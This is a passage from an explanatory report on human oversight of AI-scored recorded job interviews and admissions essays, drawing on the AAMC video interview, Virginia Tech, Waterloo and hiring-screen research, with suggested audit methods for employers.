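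Programmes also watched some groups of applicants more than others. Of the graduates of American MD-granting medical schools, 92.4% had a recording opened by at least one programme, compared with 45.5% of foreign graduates of medical schools abroad, a ratio of 0.49. This ratio compares viewing rates, not selection rates, but a recording can't help an applicant if nobody plays it. Gallahue and colleagues found no such gap by sex or race. Programmes tended to watch people with higher exam scores, although the AAMC had introduced the SVI partly to draw attention to strengths that exams don't measure.

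The logs counted a view whenever someone clicked play, so five seconds counted as much as three minutes. An employer that wants to know whether its reviewers watched should have the platform record how long each answer played, at what speed, which parts the reviewer skipped and when the reviewer entered the mark. A mark entered 50 seconds after a three-minute answer began is worth asking about, since the full answer takes 90 seconds even at double speed. Even good logs can't detect a reviewer who lets the recording run while answering email. To catch this, the employer could slip a few sample answers with agreed marks into each reviewer's list and check whether the reviewer's marks drift from them.

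### Reviewers' own biases

The AAMC trained its raters about unconscious bias, but they could still see and hear each applicant. The table shows the differences between groups' average SVI scores in standard deviations. A minus sign means the first group scored lower. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 is a medium one.

| Groups compared | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Black and White applicants | −0.04 | +0.06 |
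| Latino and White applicants | −0.22 | −0.09 |
| Asian and White applicants | −0.38 | −0.01 |
| Women and men | +0.06 | +0.21 |
| Osteopathic and MD graduates, US schools | −0.22 | −0.33 |
| US citizens from schools abroad and US MD graduates | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Foreign citizens from schools abroad and US MD graduates | −0.76 | −0.50 |

The racial differences almost disappeared in 2017. Bird and colleagues credit the longer training, but the applicants also differed between the two years. The 2016 applicants were volunteers from several specialties who received a $50 gift card, and only 11% of those invited took part. The 2017 applicants were applying in emergency medicine and knew that programmes might use the score. The AAMC also replaced all the raters. The longer training may have helped, but to test this fairly, researchers would need to give short and long training to different raters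 and have them mark the same answers.

The gaps for graduates of schools abroad remained. Bird and colleagues suggest that these applicants may have had less experience of video interviews, fewer resources for preparing, or different teaching about communication and professionalism. Raters may also have marked down unfamiliar accents, though the study didn't test this. Comparing average marks can't prove that the ratings were biased or that they were fair.

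In its later evaluation, the AAMC concluded that the SVI "does not disadvantage individuals or groups". It reported that differences between White, Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants stayed below the threshold for a small effect in all four years. The 2016 figures for Latino and Asian applicants in the table don't match that finding, although they cover only two of the four sets of questions used that year.

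Small average differences can also turn into large differences in selection. Suppose a programme had invited only 2017 applicants with a total of 22 or more, roughly the top quarter. If scores followed a bell curve with the published averages and spreads, about 26% of women and 20% of men would have qualified:

selection-rate ratio = 20% ÷ 26% = 0.77

That ratio is below the 0.8 warning level, even though the difference in averages counts as small. With a cut-off of 25, it would fall to about 0.66, because the gap between the two groups matters more towards the top of the scale. At a cut-off of 22, the ratio for foreign citizens from schools abroad, compared with American MD graduates, would be about 0.62. The AAMC advised programmes not to use the score as a cut-off, and these ratios are a good reason to follow that advice.

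An employer can calculate the same ratio for its own shortlist. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply to Farida's bank, and it invites 85 of the men and 65 of the women. The selection rates are 17% and 13%, and the ratio is 0.76. The bank should then check whether the gap comes from one question or from a few reviewers. If it assigned submissions at random, its reviewers should have seen similar applicants, so it should look more closely at any reviewer whose marks for men and women differ much more than the other reviewers' marks do.

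The ratio is much less informative for one reviewer than for the whole vacancy. If a reviewer sees 25 men and 25 women and recommends five men and four women, the ratio is 0.80. Recommending one fewer woman lowers it to 0.60. Average marks are more useful with numbers this small, though they can still mislead.

### Whether the SVI measured the right skills

Careful marking makes scores more consistent, but it can't ensure that the questions bring out the skills an employer wants. The AAMC expected SVI scores to correlate weakly with academic results and somewhat more strongly with other signs of good communication and professionalism.

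The first expectation held up. In the two years, SVI scores had correlations of 0.15 and 0.09 with Step 1, an exam in medical science. The second is harder to support, because the correlations with membership of an honour society for compassionate care were about the same (0.13 and 0.12). In 2016 the strongest correlation in the study (0.21) was with another exam of medical knowledge. These two years show barely any sign of the pattern described in the AAMC's later evaluation, which is that correlations were higher with behavioural measures than with academic ones.

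SVI scores also correlated weakly with ratings from live interviews, but the live interviews agreed so little with each other that they can hardly show whether the SVI is any good. In the study by Chung and colleagues, one interviewer at each of six programmes rated applicants without seeing their applications or SVI scores. Across 321 applicants, these ratings had a correlation of 0.13 with SVI scores. The highest correlation one can expect between two measures is the square root of their reliabilities multiplied together. With reliabilities of 0.78 for the SVI and 0.023 for the interviews, that is about 0.13. This calculation is rough because the 0.023 comes from only 34 people.

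The Wisconsin result is harder to attribute to unreliable ratings. Schnapp and colleagues averaged three or four interviewers' ratings for most applicants, which would raise a reliability of 0.26 to about 0.54 and allow a correlation of up to about 0.65. They found a correlation of 0.09, which wasn't significant. However, the interviewers had read the applications and may have been judging whether they would enjoy working with someone. It is unclear which of the two measures was responsible for the low correlation.

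Hall, Lewis and colleagues (2019), in *Standardized Video Interview Scores Correlate Poorly with Faculty and Patient Ratings*, used evidence closer to the job. They compared 36 medical students' SVI scores with ratings from patients and supervising doctors, and found correlations between 0.09 and 0.12. A study this small would miss a true correlation of 0.3 more often than not, so it can rule out only a strong relationship.

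The most important question was whether SVI scores predicted how well new doctors performed, and the AAMC still couldn't answer it when it wrote its evaluation. It had worked with 17 residency programmes, but they used their rating scales differently, so it had to analyse each one separately, and each had only 5 to 25 doctors with usable data. Employers will often face the same difficulty, because a single vacancy produces few hires and managers don't all rate them the same way.

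### Why the AAMC ended it

Applicants disliked the SVI even though people marked every answer. Deiorio, Jarou and colleagues (2019) surveyed applicants in its first operational year for *Applicant Reactions to the AAMC Standardized Video Interview*. Immediately after recording their answers, 38.1% said they were satisfied with the interview overall. Later, only about 20% agreed that it had let them describe their communication skills or their knowledge of professional behaviour.

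Some of this was disappointment over scores. The share of respondents who thought the questions were relevant to a resident's work fell from 66.9% before they got their scores to 18.6% afterwards. Among applicants in the top quarter, 40% were satisfied with what the SVI conveyed about their communication skills, compared with 3% in the bottom quarter. But even in the top quarter, where applicants had the most to gain, fewer than half were satisfied.

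Residency programmes were also unenthusiastic about the SVI score. In a survey by Gallahue and colleagues, about half of programmes considered the score at some point, most often to break ties, and 70% said it wasn't important in deciding whom to interview. The review *Video-based interviewing in medicine* describes a 2019 study by Husain and colleagues in which the score changed the likelihood of an invitation for 7% of applicants.

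In 2017 the AMA resolved to press for a delay in extending the SVI to other specialties until data showed that it predicted residents' performance. In 2019 eleven emergency medicine organisations asked the AAMC to stop using and studying it. In their letter, published in EMRA's *The EM Community Stands Up for Students* (2019), they objected that there was no conclusive evidence linking scores to performance, that nobody knew who would eventually pay, and that students didn't think the SVI helped them. For the first point they relied partly on *Comparison of the Standardized Video Interview and Interview Assessments of Professionalism* (Hopson, Dorfsman and colleagues, 2019) as evidence that interviewers' own assessments differed significantly from SVI scores. They also noted that one company was charging $497 to $2,997 for SVI preparation.

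EMRA, which represents doctors training in emergency medicine, added its own complaint that the SVI judged people's interpersonal skills by having them speak to "an inanimate object". Better raters wouldn't have resolved this complaint, because it is about the recording.

The AAMC maintained that the SVI was reliable and valid but dropped it after the 2020 application cycle, saying that emergency medicine had lost interest and that the programme would be difficult to extend to every specialty. The workload makes the second reason easy to understand. According to figures quoted by Gallahue and colleagues, about 35,600 people from the four main applicant groups sought residency posts in 2018. Watching 18 minutes of answers from each of them once would take nearly 10,700 hours. The AAMC had spent several years studying computer scoring as a way to avoid this work, but concluded that it wasn't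 ready for operational use.

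## Keeping the score while limiting its influence

An employer that wants to keep an automated score because it predicts something useful, or that can't pay two people to watch every recording, can still control when reviewers see the score and what happens when they disagree with it. The best-documented examples are universities that use AI to score short written answers in admissions. Reviewing one of those answers takes about two minutes, so it is easier than watching ten minutes of Farida's interview.

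### Rating before seeing the score

In this arrangement, the platform hides the score until the reviewer has entered a mark and a short reason. It then shows the score and lets the reviewer change the mark, but keeps the original. Farida's reviewer might give her a 4, then lower it to a 3 after seeing the software's 2.4. The bank could then see that the score lowered her mark by a point, whereas it would have only the 3 if the reviewer had seen the score first.

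*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) reports an experiment in which 199 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with an AI's help. Some saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first, including one that asked for a decision before showing the suggestion. The three designs reduced over-reliance compared with the explanations, but people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. An employer that asks reviewers which screen they prefer may therefore choose one that does less to limit the score's influence.

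*Who Goes First?* (2022), by Fogliato and colleagues, studied 19 veterinary radiologists looking for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to accept its mistakes, but also less likely to accept its correct advice. Recording an answer first didn't make the task take longer.

Neither study looked at hiring or used a rubric. They make it likely that rating before seeing a score reduces the score's influence, but an employer can't assume that the final marks will be more accurate. The employer could instead use the reviewer's first mark as their contribution and not allow changes.

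Syracuse University will have AI "conduct the first review" of transcripts and attach a short summary to each application, according to Higher Ed Dive's *Syracuse University adds AI review to undergraduate admissions*. Putting grades on a common scale requires less judgment than assessing an interview. If AI also reviewed recorded interviews first, reviewers would see its assessment before forming their own.

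### Showing the score only when there is a disagreement

A platform can also compare the reviewer's mark with the software's while keeping the software's hidden. If the two are close, the reviewer moves on. If they are far apart, the platform reveals the software's mark and prompts the reviewer to look again. Most marks then stay free of the software's influence, and the reviewer spends extra time only where one of the marks may be wrong.

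The original reviewer may not be the best person to look again. The radiologists who recorded their judgment before seeing the AI's were less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with the AI. Reviewers may also learn that a mark near the middle of the scale rarely leads to extra work. An employer can avoid both problems by sending the submission to someone else, who sees neither mark.

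### Virginia Tech and Waterloo

Virginia Tech, a public university in the US, uses this kind of check on admissions essays. Applicants write four answers of up to 120 words each. Until 2025, two people scored each answer on a 12-point scale, and a third read it if their scores differed by more than four points. The university then replaced one of the two readers with a language model (Virginia Tech, 2025). A second person now reads the answer if the human and AI scores differ by more than two points.

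The university received 57,622 applications for 2025, so one reading of every essay takes

57,622 × 4 × 2 minutes ÷ 60 = about 7,700 hours

That is close to the saving of at least 8,000 hours that Juan Espinoza, who runs enrolment at Virginia Tech, claims in the Los Angeles Times article *AI is scoring college essays and conducting interviews* (2026). Disagreements reduce the saving. If one essay in ten needed a second person, the extra readings would take about 770 hours, though the old process also needed some third readings. A university doesn't have to do this just because it has many applicants. At UCLA, two people evaluate each of more than 145,000 first-year applicants.

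Virginia Tech's *FAQs* (2025) say that the AI is there to "confirm, not replace" the human score and that people make all admissions decisions. They don't explain whether readers can see the AI's score before entering their own, or how the university combines the two. Both matter. Suppose a reader would have given an essay 9 and the AI gives it 6. The three-point gap would bring in another person. But if the reader sees the 6 first, anchors on it and gives the essay 8, the gap is only two points and nobody else reads the essay.

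In a Forbes interview reposted as COWC's *Humans And AI Collaborate To Review College Admission Essays*, Espinoza said the university's researchers had shown their system to be "as effective as a real person". He gave no figures, and neither the announcement nor the FAQ has any. The abstract for Espinoza and Pacheco's April 2026 conference session, *Admissions in the Age of AI*, contains a promise of a case study but no results.

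Louis Hickman, the psychologist who leads Virginia Tech's research team, co-wrote *Using artificial intelligence to assess personal qualities in college admissions* (2023), in which AI reproduced people's coding of admissions essays across different groups of applicants. This result makes the approach plausible, but the study didn't test the tool the university uses now.

The University of Waterloo in Canada has a similar check on its Admission Information Form, which applicants to engineering, mathematics and a few other programmes complete. In 2024 Waterloo planned to have two people read each anonymous form and a third join them if their scores were "widely disparate" (Newell Kelly, 2024, *Future undergraduate admissions update*). It now uses AI alongside human scorers, and a second person reviews the form if the scores "differ significantly", according to its *Admission Information Form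 (AIF) and other supplementary forms*. The university doesn't publish the scoring scale or how large a gap counts as significant.

The human readers include trained alumni volunteers, and the AI assesses the forms independently, according to Tech Newsday's *Ontario university uses AI and alumni to review competitive applications* (2026). That report calls the extra person a third human reader, but Waterloo's own page, which is the better guide to its process, says second.

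The University of Waterloo says grades matter most but doesn't disclose how much the form counts. The form can still decide who gets in. Waterloo's *Basis for admission decisions 2026* lists the form's score among the most significant factors in mathematics, which had more than 13,000 applications for about 1,150 places. In most engineering programmes, the form and an optional recorded interview played "a significant role for applicants with similar averages". Waterloo describes AI scoring for the form but not for the interview.

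Recorded interviews can have the same check without AI. Kira Talent, which sells an interview platform, quotes an admissions officer whose programme has two people score each applicant separately and calls in a third if they disagree.

### Errors too small to trigger another reading

Suppose a university averages the human and AI scores. This is only an illustration, since Virginia Tech hasn't said that it does so. An essay deserves 9 out of 12, and the reader gives it 9, but the AI gives it 7. The gap is exactly two points, so no third reading follows:

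(9 + 7) ÷ 2 = 8

The applicant has lost one point because of the AI's error. If the AI makes the same mistake on all four essays, the applicant loses four of a possible 48 points.

Under Virginia Tech's old rule, two people could differ by four points without anyone else reading the essay, so one bad score could move an average by two points. The new limit catches smaller gaps. But human readers make different mistakes, and an applicant whose essay was misjudged by one reader would probably have had a different reader for another essay. The same AI scores everyone, so it can repeat one mistake thousands of times.

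Suppose the AI underrates a particular style of writing by two points, which lowers those applicants' averages by one. If average scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of two points, a cut-off that 10% of other applicants clear would admit only about 4% of equally good applicants who write in that style. The selection-rate ratio would be about 0.37. Some gaps between the AI's and the human reader's scores would exceed two points by chance and bring in another reader, so the harm would be smaller, and smaller still where essays count for less than grades.

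The rule also misses errors that people and software share, such as a dislike of roundabout storytelling.

The same thing could easily happen to Farida. Suppose her reviewer gives her 3 overall and the software gives her 2.4 on a scale from 0 to 5. A limit in proportion to Virginia Tech's would be about 0.9, so a difference of 0.6 wouldn't lead anyone else to watch her interview. Her average would be 2.7, below the bank's pass mark of 3.

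Low confidence from the software could also trigger human review. Texas has people check the state school test answers that its AI scores with low confidence, according to *Texas used AI to grade its statewide test* (2026), from the conservative American outlet The Blaze. This can't catch wrong scores that the AI gives with high confidence. The article reports that families requested rescoring 64,489 times in 2026 and that about 13,300 scores went up. Families presumably ask when a score looks too low, so these figures don't give the error rate for all answers. The article blames AI, but it attributes 42% of the recorded errors to people.

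### How reliable the AI is as a second reader

A disagreement rule works best if the AI is about as good as the person it replaces and makes different mistakes. The general evidence on essay scoring is mixed. *Agreement Between Large Language Models and Human Raters in Essay Scoring* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 65 studies and found that agreement was generally moderate to good.

Individual results can be much worse. *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of Large Language Models for Automated Assessment* (2025) compared five language models with human raters on 67 Italian psychology essays, using a four-part rubric. Agreement was consistently low and not statistically significant. Each model's marks also varied considerably when it scored the same essays three times, so an AI can be inconsistent even though, as Espinoza points out, it doesn't get tired. The five models were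 general-purpose, whereas Virginia Tech trained its own on past essays and scores.

According to the full title of *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026), agreement is specific to the model, the prompt and the institution. An employer should therefore test its own software on its own submissions and retest it after an update.

AI also seems to make some kinds of error more often than others. In research by the University of Cambridge (2026), AI systems matched examiners' broad grade bands between 35% and 65% of the time. They routinely undervalued the work that examiners ranked highest and overvalued some of the weakest. They also gave too much credit for length, vocabulary and complex sentences. Undervaluing the best work is especially harmful when there are ten applicants for each place, because the strongest applicants are the ones competing for it. The researchers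 nevertheless suggest using AI as a "second pair of eyes" to find marking errors.

Applicants' use of AI adds to the problem. ETS, an American testing organisation, found that its automated scorer gave AI-generated essays higher marks than human raters did. Someone who reads out an AI-written answer in a recorded interview might get a similar advantage from software that scores only the transcript, though the study didn't test speech.

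### Explanations and training

Explaining a score may not help reviewers spot a bad one, though employers often hope it will. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), by Bansal and colleagues, people judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law-school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their results, but adding explanations didn't improve them further. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

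The Joint Research Centre's professionals also had a kind of explanation, a grade for each characteristic, and they followed the discriminatory AI no less than the fair one. A sentence such as "limited evidence of adaptability" could sound just as convincing beside Farida's 2.4, even though she had given a good example. An explanation would be more useful if it let the reviewer check something quickly, for example by linking to the part of the recording that supposedly lacked evidence. Reviewers should still hear the whole answer, since the missing evidence might be somewhere else.

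Training seems to help most when people see the software fail. In *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids* (2008), Bahner, Hüper and Manzey had 24 people diagnose faults in a simulated industrial system with automated advice. Those who had met some wrong advice during training checked later recommendations more thoroughly, but sometimes still followed a wrong one. The study is small, old and far removed from interviews, but its method is easy to copy. Reviewers could practise on submissions with a few wrong scores and then learn which scores were wrong.

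More training doesn't always help. Longer sessions didn't bring the AAMC's raters into closer agreement, and the evidence that taking an implicit association test first helps is weak. Neither result is about whether people can learn to distrust a bad score.

### Agreement and override rates

Employers can easily count how often reviewers agree with the software, but the figure is hard to interpret. High agreement doesn't show over-reliance. Suppose the software and a reviewer who never sees its score each make the right decision 97% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in about 94% of cases:

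(0.97 × 0.97) + (0.03 × 0.03) = 0.94

The score had no influence at all. Another reviewer could reach 94% by copying the software almost every time.

The GMAT, a business-school admissions test, once paired a human marker with a machine. Their scores differed by more than one point on a six-point scale in under 5% of cases, according to Applerouth's *AI Will Soon Be Reading & Evaluating Some College Admissions Essays*. That is close agreement, but it doesn't show which score was right when they differed, or how often both were wrong.

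A low override rate doesn't show that decisions are accurate either. If the software makes the wrong recommendation for 20 applicants in 100 and reviewers override it only five times, at least 15 decisions are wrong.

Correlations can also mislead, because software that scores everyone two points too low still correlates perfectly with the correct scores. An employer that averages the software's scores with people's scores should also check the size and direction of the differences between them, separately for each group of applicants.

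### Comparing reviewers with and without the score

In a better test, the employer randomly splits submissions that the software scored highly into two groups and shows reviewers the scores for only one group. Reviewers then recommend whom to advance from each group. Because the split is random, the two groups should be about equally good.

If 62% of highly scored applicants advance when reviewers see the score and 50% advance when they don't, showing the score raises the rate by 12 percentage points. It changes the outcome for about one in eight of these applicants, or more if it also leads reviewers to reject some they would otherwise have advanced.

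The result is only an estimate. With *n* submissions in each group, its standard error is

√[(0.62 × 0.38 + 0.50 × 0.50) ÷ *n*]

With 400 in each group, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of error of 6.8 points, so the true influence could plausibly be from about 5 to 19 points.

| Submissions in each group | Margin of error | Plausible range |
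|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.7 points | −2 to 26 |
| 150 | ±11.2 points | 1 to 23 |
| 400 | ±6.8 points | 5 to 19 |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | 8 to 16 |

Farida's bank has about 300 submissions above its pass mark, enough for two groups of 150. With a test this small, the bank could probably show that the score influences reviewers, but not how much. If the test found no significant difference between the groups, that would be poor evidence that reviewers are independent of the score.

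Each reviewer should rate some submissions with the score and some without, so that a difference in strictness between reviewers doesn't look like an effect of the score. The margins above assume independent decisions, so they will be somewhat too narrow if reviewers respond to scores very differently from one another. Reviewers should also recommend everyone they think is good enough, because if the bank fixed the number of places, advancing one applicant would push out another.

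The bank should run the same test on low-scored submissions, where the harm to someone like Farida would appear. If 20% advance with the score hidden and 12% with it shown, showing the score has lowered their chances by eight percentage points. Past submissions are safer to use than current ones, because nobody's application then depends on which group it falls into. But reviewers may be more careful if they know they are taking part in a test.

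### Planting wrong scores

The score's influence on reviewers is helpful if the software is right about the extra 12% who advance. To find out whether reviewers notice the software's mistakes, the employer can deliberately include some wrong scores.

An employer can test how much the score sways reviewers by using submissions that a panel has already marked without seeing any score. Suppose the panel judged 200 of them weak. The employer randomly gives 100 a false "top tier" label and shows the other 100 without a score. If reviewers advance 22 of the first group and 8 of the second, the false label has raised the share advanced by 14 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 10 points. The employer should also put false low scores on strong submissions, since reviewers may catch one kind of mistake and miss the other.

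The planted errors have to be believable. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' study detectably resisted advice only when it was severely biased, so a test that gives excellent answers the lowest possible score could make reviewers look more alert than they are. An error of one tier, or about a point on a five-point scale, is a harder test. The employer should mix the submissions containing planted errors with many correctly scored ones, because reviewers who see an error every few minutes will start looking for them.

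No applicant's result should depend on a false score, so the employer can test reviewers on old submissions and keep the false scores out of the applicants' records. Afterwards it can show reviewers which errors they missed. This also gives them experience of bad advice, which made people check more carefully in Bahner and colleagues' study.

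## How the platform still shapes outcomes when scoring is off

People can review only the submissions that reach them. Suppose Farida's bank adds an automated CV screen before its recorded interview. The screen picks 300 of 1,000 applicants to invite, and 240 of those finish recording. Scoring is off, and reviewers watch all 240 submissions from start to finish. The bank can truthfully say that people review every submission, but they have assessed only 24% of the applicants:

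240 ÷ 1,000 = 24%

Software turned away 700 people, and another 60 never finished. The remaining 240 answered under conditions set on the platform, and their reviewers may be reading a transcript or working through a list sorted by software. Some of these influences come from AI, while others would affect any recorded interview.

| Influence | Where it comes from | What the employer can do |
|---|---|---|
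| Screening before the interview | AI | Remove it, or measure whom it wrongly rejects |
| The same vendor screening for many employers | AI | Disclose the vendor's name |
| Time limits and question wording | Recorded format | Change them and measure the effect |
| Retakes | Recorded format | Give everyone the same number |
| Applicants' equipment and surroundings | Recorded format | Reduce the differences, but not remove them |
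| Missing captions | Recorded format | Remove the problem by adding them |
| Applicants performing for an AI | Beliefs about AI | Reduce it with a clear notice, and measure it |
| Withdrawal | Mostly the recorded format | Measure it, and offer another kind of interview |
| Transcription errors | AI | Measure them, or have reviewers use the recordings |
| Summaries | AI | Remove them |
| List order | Ordinary software | Remove the effect with a random order |

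### Screening before anyone records an answer

Software can influence who applies. HireVue sells a chatbot that picks the most relevant jobs for each candidate, and a tool called Find My Fit that recommends jobs based on people's preferences and work styles. If neither shows Farida the graduate post, she may never apply, in which case the bank's figures won't include her.

Screening is easier to see when it happens after people apply. AAMC's *AI will now read your medical school application* describes how the Zucker School of Medicine in New York handles about 5,000 applications a year. An AI recommends some applicants for interview, marks others for further review and identifies those who don't meet the baseline criteria. This leaves 1,500 to 2,000 applications for the admissions committee, so 60% to 70% of applicants never reach it. The committee invites about 800 people to interview. Admissions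 leaders stress that staff check the AI's recommendations, but quickly confirming that someone misses the criteria is different from weighing the whole application, as a committee member would.

In pilot tests, the school's AI repeatedly made the same recommendations as its human reviewers, which is reassuring only if the reviewers were right. The school's consultant tried to keep the AI from copying the reviewers' biases by withholding names, birthplaces and photos from it.

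*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study that Kathleen Creel co-wrote, has much more data, covering about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. The data came from the vendor pymetrics, whose applicants played online games, and not from HireVue. The Money Talks News report mentions the study's racial disparities just after HireVue's market share, so a reader could easily think they were HireVue's. The study is about early screening and doesn't cover CVs or recorded interviews.

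For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees from that of random people in its database. The model then recommended applicants whose gameplay looked more like the employees'. On average, it didn't recommend 41.8% of applicants. Bommasani and colleagues treat this as a rejection, because each position had about 2,400 applications and employers were unlikely to read them all. The researchers didn't see whom the employers interviewed.

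Across all the jobs, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a selection-rate ratio of 0.90. But an overall ratio can hide large differences in individual jobs. Suppose one job's model recommends 60 of 100 White applicants and 40 of 100 Black applicants, and another does the reverse. The overall rates would be equal, even though each job has a ratio of 0.67.

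When the researchers examined positions separately, 10.6% of those with enough data had a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants. These positions received about 26% of the applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% and 15%. The researchers think the true number of affected positions is higher, because only about 40% of applicants stated their race and they excluded positions where fewer than 30 applicants did.

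The study also followed people who applied for several jobs. Of those who applied for four, 10% got no recommendation at all. If every job turned away 41.8% of applicants independently, the figure would be about 3%:

0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 × 0.418 = 0.03

This is a rough comparison, but Bommasani and colleagues found a similar excess after accounting for each position's rejection rate. One likely cause is that pymetrics reused an applicant's gameplay for 330 days, so a poor session could count against them at several companies.

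Another possible explanation is that some people are weaker applicants for most jobs and would be rejected repeatedly whoever did the screening. The researchers compared their results with an experiment that sent 83,000 fictitious applications to large American firms, where rejections looked independent. But the CVs in that experiment were designed to be about equally appealing, so the firms had few differences in quality to agree on. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the excess in repeated rejections is due to firms sharing a vendor.

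No single employer can measure this effect, because it sees only its own applicants. The bank can at least tell applicants which vendor screens them.

The bank can measure its CV screen more directly by inviting a random sample of the 700 rejected applicants to record answers and mixing their recordings with the others. Suppose 50 of them do, and reviewers who don't know which group they came from would advance five. That suggests the screen is missing about 70 good applicants, although with such a small sample the true number could plausibly be from about 30 to 150. The bank would also have to change its notice, because "We do not use software to score, rank or reject applicants" stopped being true when it added the CV screen.

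### Time limits, questions and retakes

Farida ran out of time before she could explain how her rebuilt study turned out. That cost her marks, and no AI was involved.

Orji (2025), in *How asynchronous video interview design features influence interviewees' experience*, ran several mock recorded interviews in which trained people rated the answers, so the results reflect the format rather than automated scoring. In one experiment, 185 participants had one, three or five minutes per question, and those with three minutes got the highest marks. The time limit affected how clear and relevant the answers seemed, but not how competent the participants seemed. An employer that allows only one minute may therefore be marking candidates down for having to compress their answers.

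Longer time limits can also hurt applicants, who may keep talking after they have answered the question. In a live interview, people can tell from a nod or a new question that they have said enough. In another mock interview, where participants had only a countdown, about 80% of the 114 kept talking after finishing at least one answer. Raters who heard the answers only up to that point gave higher marks for performance and persuasiveness than raters who heard everything. The two groups of raters were different people, so some of the gap could be a difference in strictness. That is less likely to be the whole explanation, though, because the groups did not differ in how engaging they rated the answers.

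Question wording also affects marks. Orji asked 274 participants about a time they had handled multiple demands, adding "at your best" to the question for some of them. The added phrase led to higher marks and more specific stories. But marks correlated most closely with participants' ratings of their own job performance when the question had the ordinary wording and they had little time to prepare. Unlimited preparation time made no difference to marks, although earlier research had found that it helped.

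The bank can test its settings by giving volunteers different time limits and having reviewers mark the answers. It can also easily fix Farida's problem by adding "and tell us how it turned out" to the question. If unplanned follow-up questions matter for the job, the bank needs to hold a live interview later in the process.

Retakes are harder to judge. Orji suggests that re-recording an answer may make some applicants feel in control and lead others to second-guess themselves. If the bank allows unlimited attempts, someone with a free evening might record an answer ten times, while Farida records hers once before her flatmates come home, and the reviewer would see one video from each. Allowing everyone a single retake, plus another after a technical fault, removes most of that difference.

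Switching off AI scoring doesn't give everyone a quiet room or a good microphone. A university could lend applicants a room and a computer, but an employer with applicants in several countries would find that difficult. The employer could let them answer by audio alone, and ask reviewers to report poor sound so that it can check whether applicants with poor sound get lower marks.

### Disability access and the Intuit complaint

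A missing caption can put an applicant at a disadvantage before anyone assesses the answer. A complaint on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman known as D.K. makes this allegation, among others, against HireVue and Intuit, an American financial-software company. Public Justice (2025), one of the groups behind the complaint, says they filed it with the Colorado Civil Rights Division and the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. These are government agencies, not courts, although Money Talks News refers to a lawsuit.

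According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had worked at Intuit for several years and received good feedback and annual bonuses before she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. She speaks with a deaf accent, and the complaint alleges that HireVue's system was unlikely to recognise her speech accurately. Bloomberg Government's *Intuit, HireVue Accused of AI Job Bias Against Deaf Woman* (2025) reports her claim that some spoken questions and instructions had no subtitles.

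D.K. says she asked for human captioning and Intuit refused. After the company turned her down, she allegedly received AI-generated feedback advising her to "practice active listening", according to Law and the Workplace's *Another Legal Challenge to an AI Interviewing Tool* (2025). Her complaint alone doesn't establish that these claims are true.

If the events happened as alleged, switching off automated scoring would have solved only part of the problem. It would have removed any score based on a bad transcript, and probably the automated feedback. D.K. would still have faced questions without subtitles, and her reviewers might have struggled to understand her or read the same bad transcript.

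An employer can prevent the caption problem by checking every question and instruction before it invites anyone. It should also offer alternatives, such as written or signed answers or a live interview with an interpreter, and name a person who can arrange them. Applicants who can't use the platform may be unable to request an alternative if they can only do so through the platform.

### Applicants who think an AI is judging them

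People answer differently when they expect an AI to assess them. *From Opacity to Transparency*, by Akshat Lakhiwal of the University of Georgia and three colleagues, reports eight studies of this effect. In the first main experiment, people who expected an AI to evaluate their interview were more stressed and presented themselves more deceptively than those who expected a human.

*Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026), the university's own account, reports that participants admitted to exaggerating more for an AI, and an analysis of their videos supported this. They said they needed to embellish because they didn't know what the system would reward. The AI gave them scores as high as those of people who described the same qualifications honestly.

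People who watched the videos seemed to notice the exaggeration and generally gave those applicants lower marks. This is a good argument for human review, but only if reviewers don't see the AI score. In the second main experiment, evaluators who saw AI scores anchored on them and gave less weight to their own judgement, which is more direct evidence for recorded interviews than the CV experiments provide. Still, it would be unwise to rely on reviewers to detect lies. *Comparing job applicant deception in asynchronous vs synchronous video interviews* (Suen and Hung, 2025) describes people's accuracy at spotting this kind of deception as limited.

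Applicants also guess at what an AI will reward. Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse (2025), in *AI assessment changes human behavior*, found that people presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they expected an AI to assess them, largely because they believed it would give more weight to analysis. In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a college. Those expecting an AI rated their approach to a task 6.00 out of 7 for analysis, compared with 5.59 for those expecting a person. If Farida shares that belief, she might list her data sources and leave out how she persuaded her supervisor to accept a new plan, even though the persuasion may interest her reviewer more.

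This evidence comes from people's descriptions of themselves rather than recorded answers, and the differences were fairly small. But the effect appeared repeatedly, including among 278 freelancers applying for what they thought was an ordinary job, though the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment in that group.

Telling candidates that people will review their answers should therefore help, and the evidence suggests that saying nothing won't. Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 people who had taken a game-based hiring test whose provider hadn't said who or what would assess them. On a scale from 1 (entirely human) to 7 (entirely algorithm), they rated the assessor 4.69 on average. In another experiment, researchers told people to expect an AI assessor and, some days later, to expect a person. The participants described themselves as less analytical the second time.

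None of this evidence comes from testing a notice on a platform that applicants already associate with AI. Farida may have read that HireVue analyses faces, which it stopped doing years ago, and so not believe the bank. The bank could check whether applicants believe the notice by asking them the same 1-to-7 question after they finish, and promising that reviewers won't see their answers. If most still suspect that an algorithm is scoring them, the notice isn't working.

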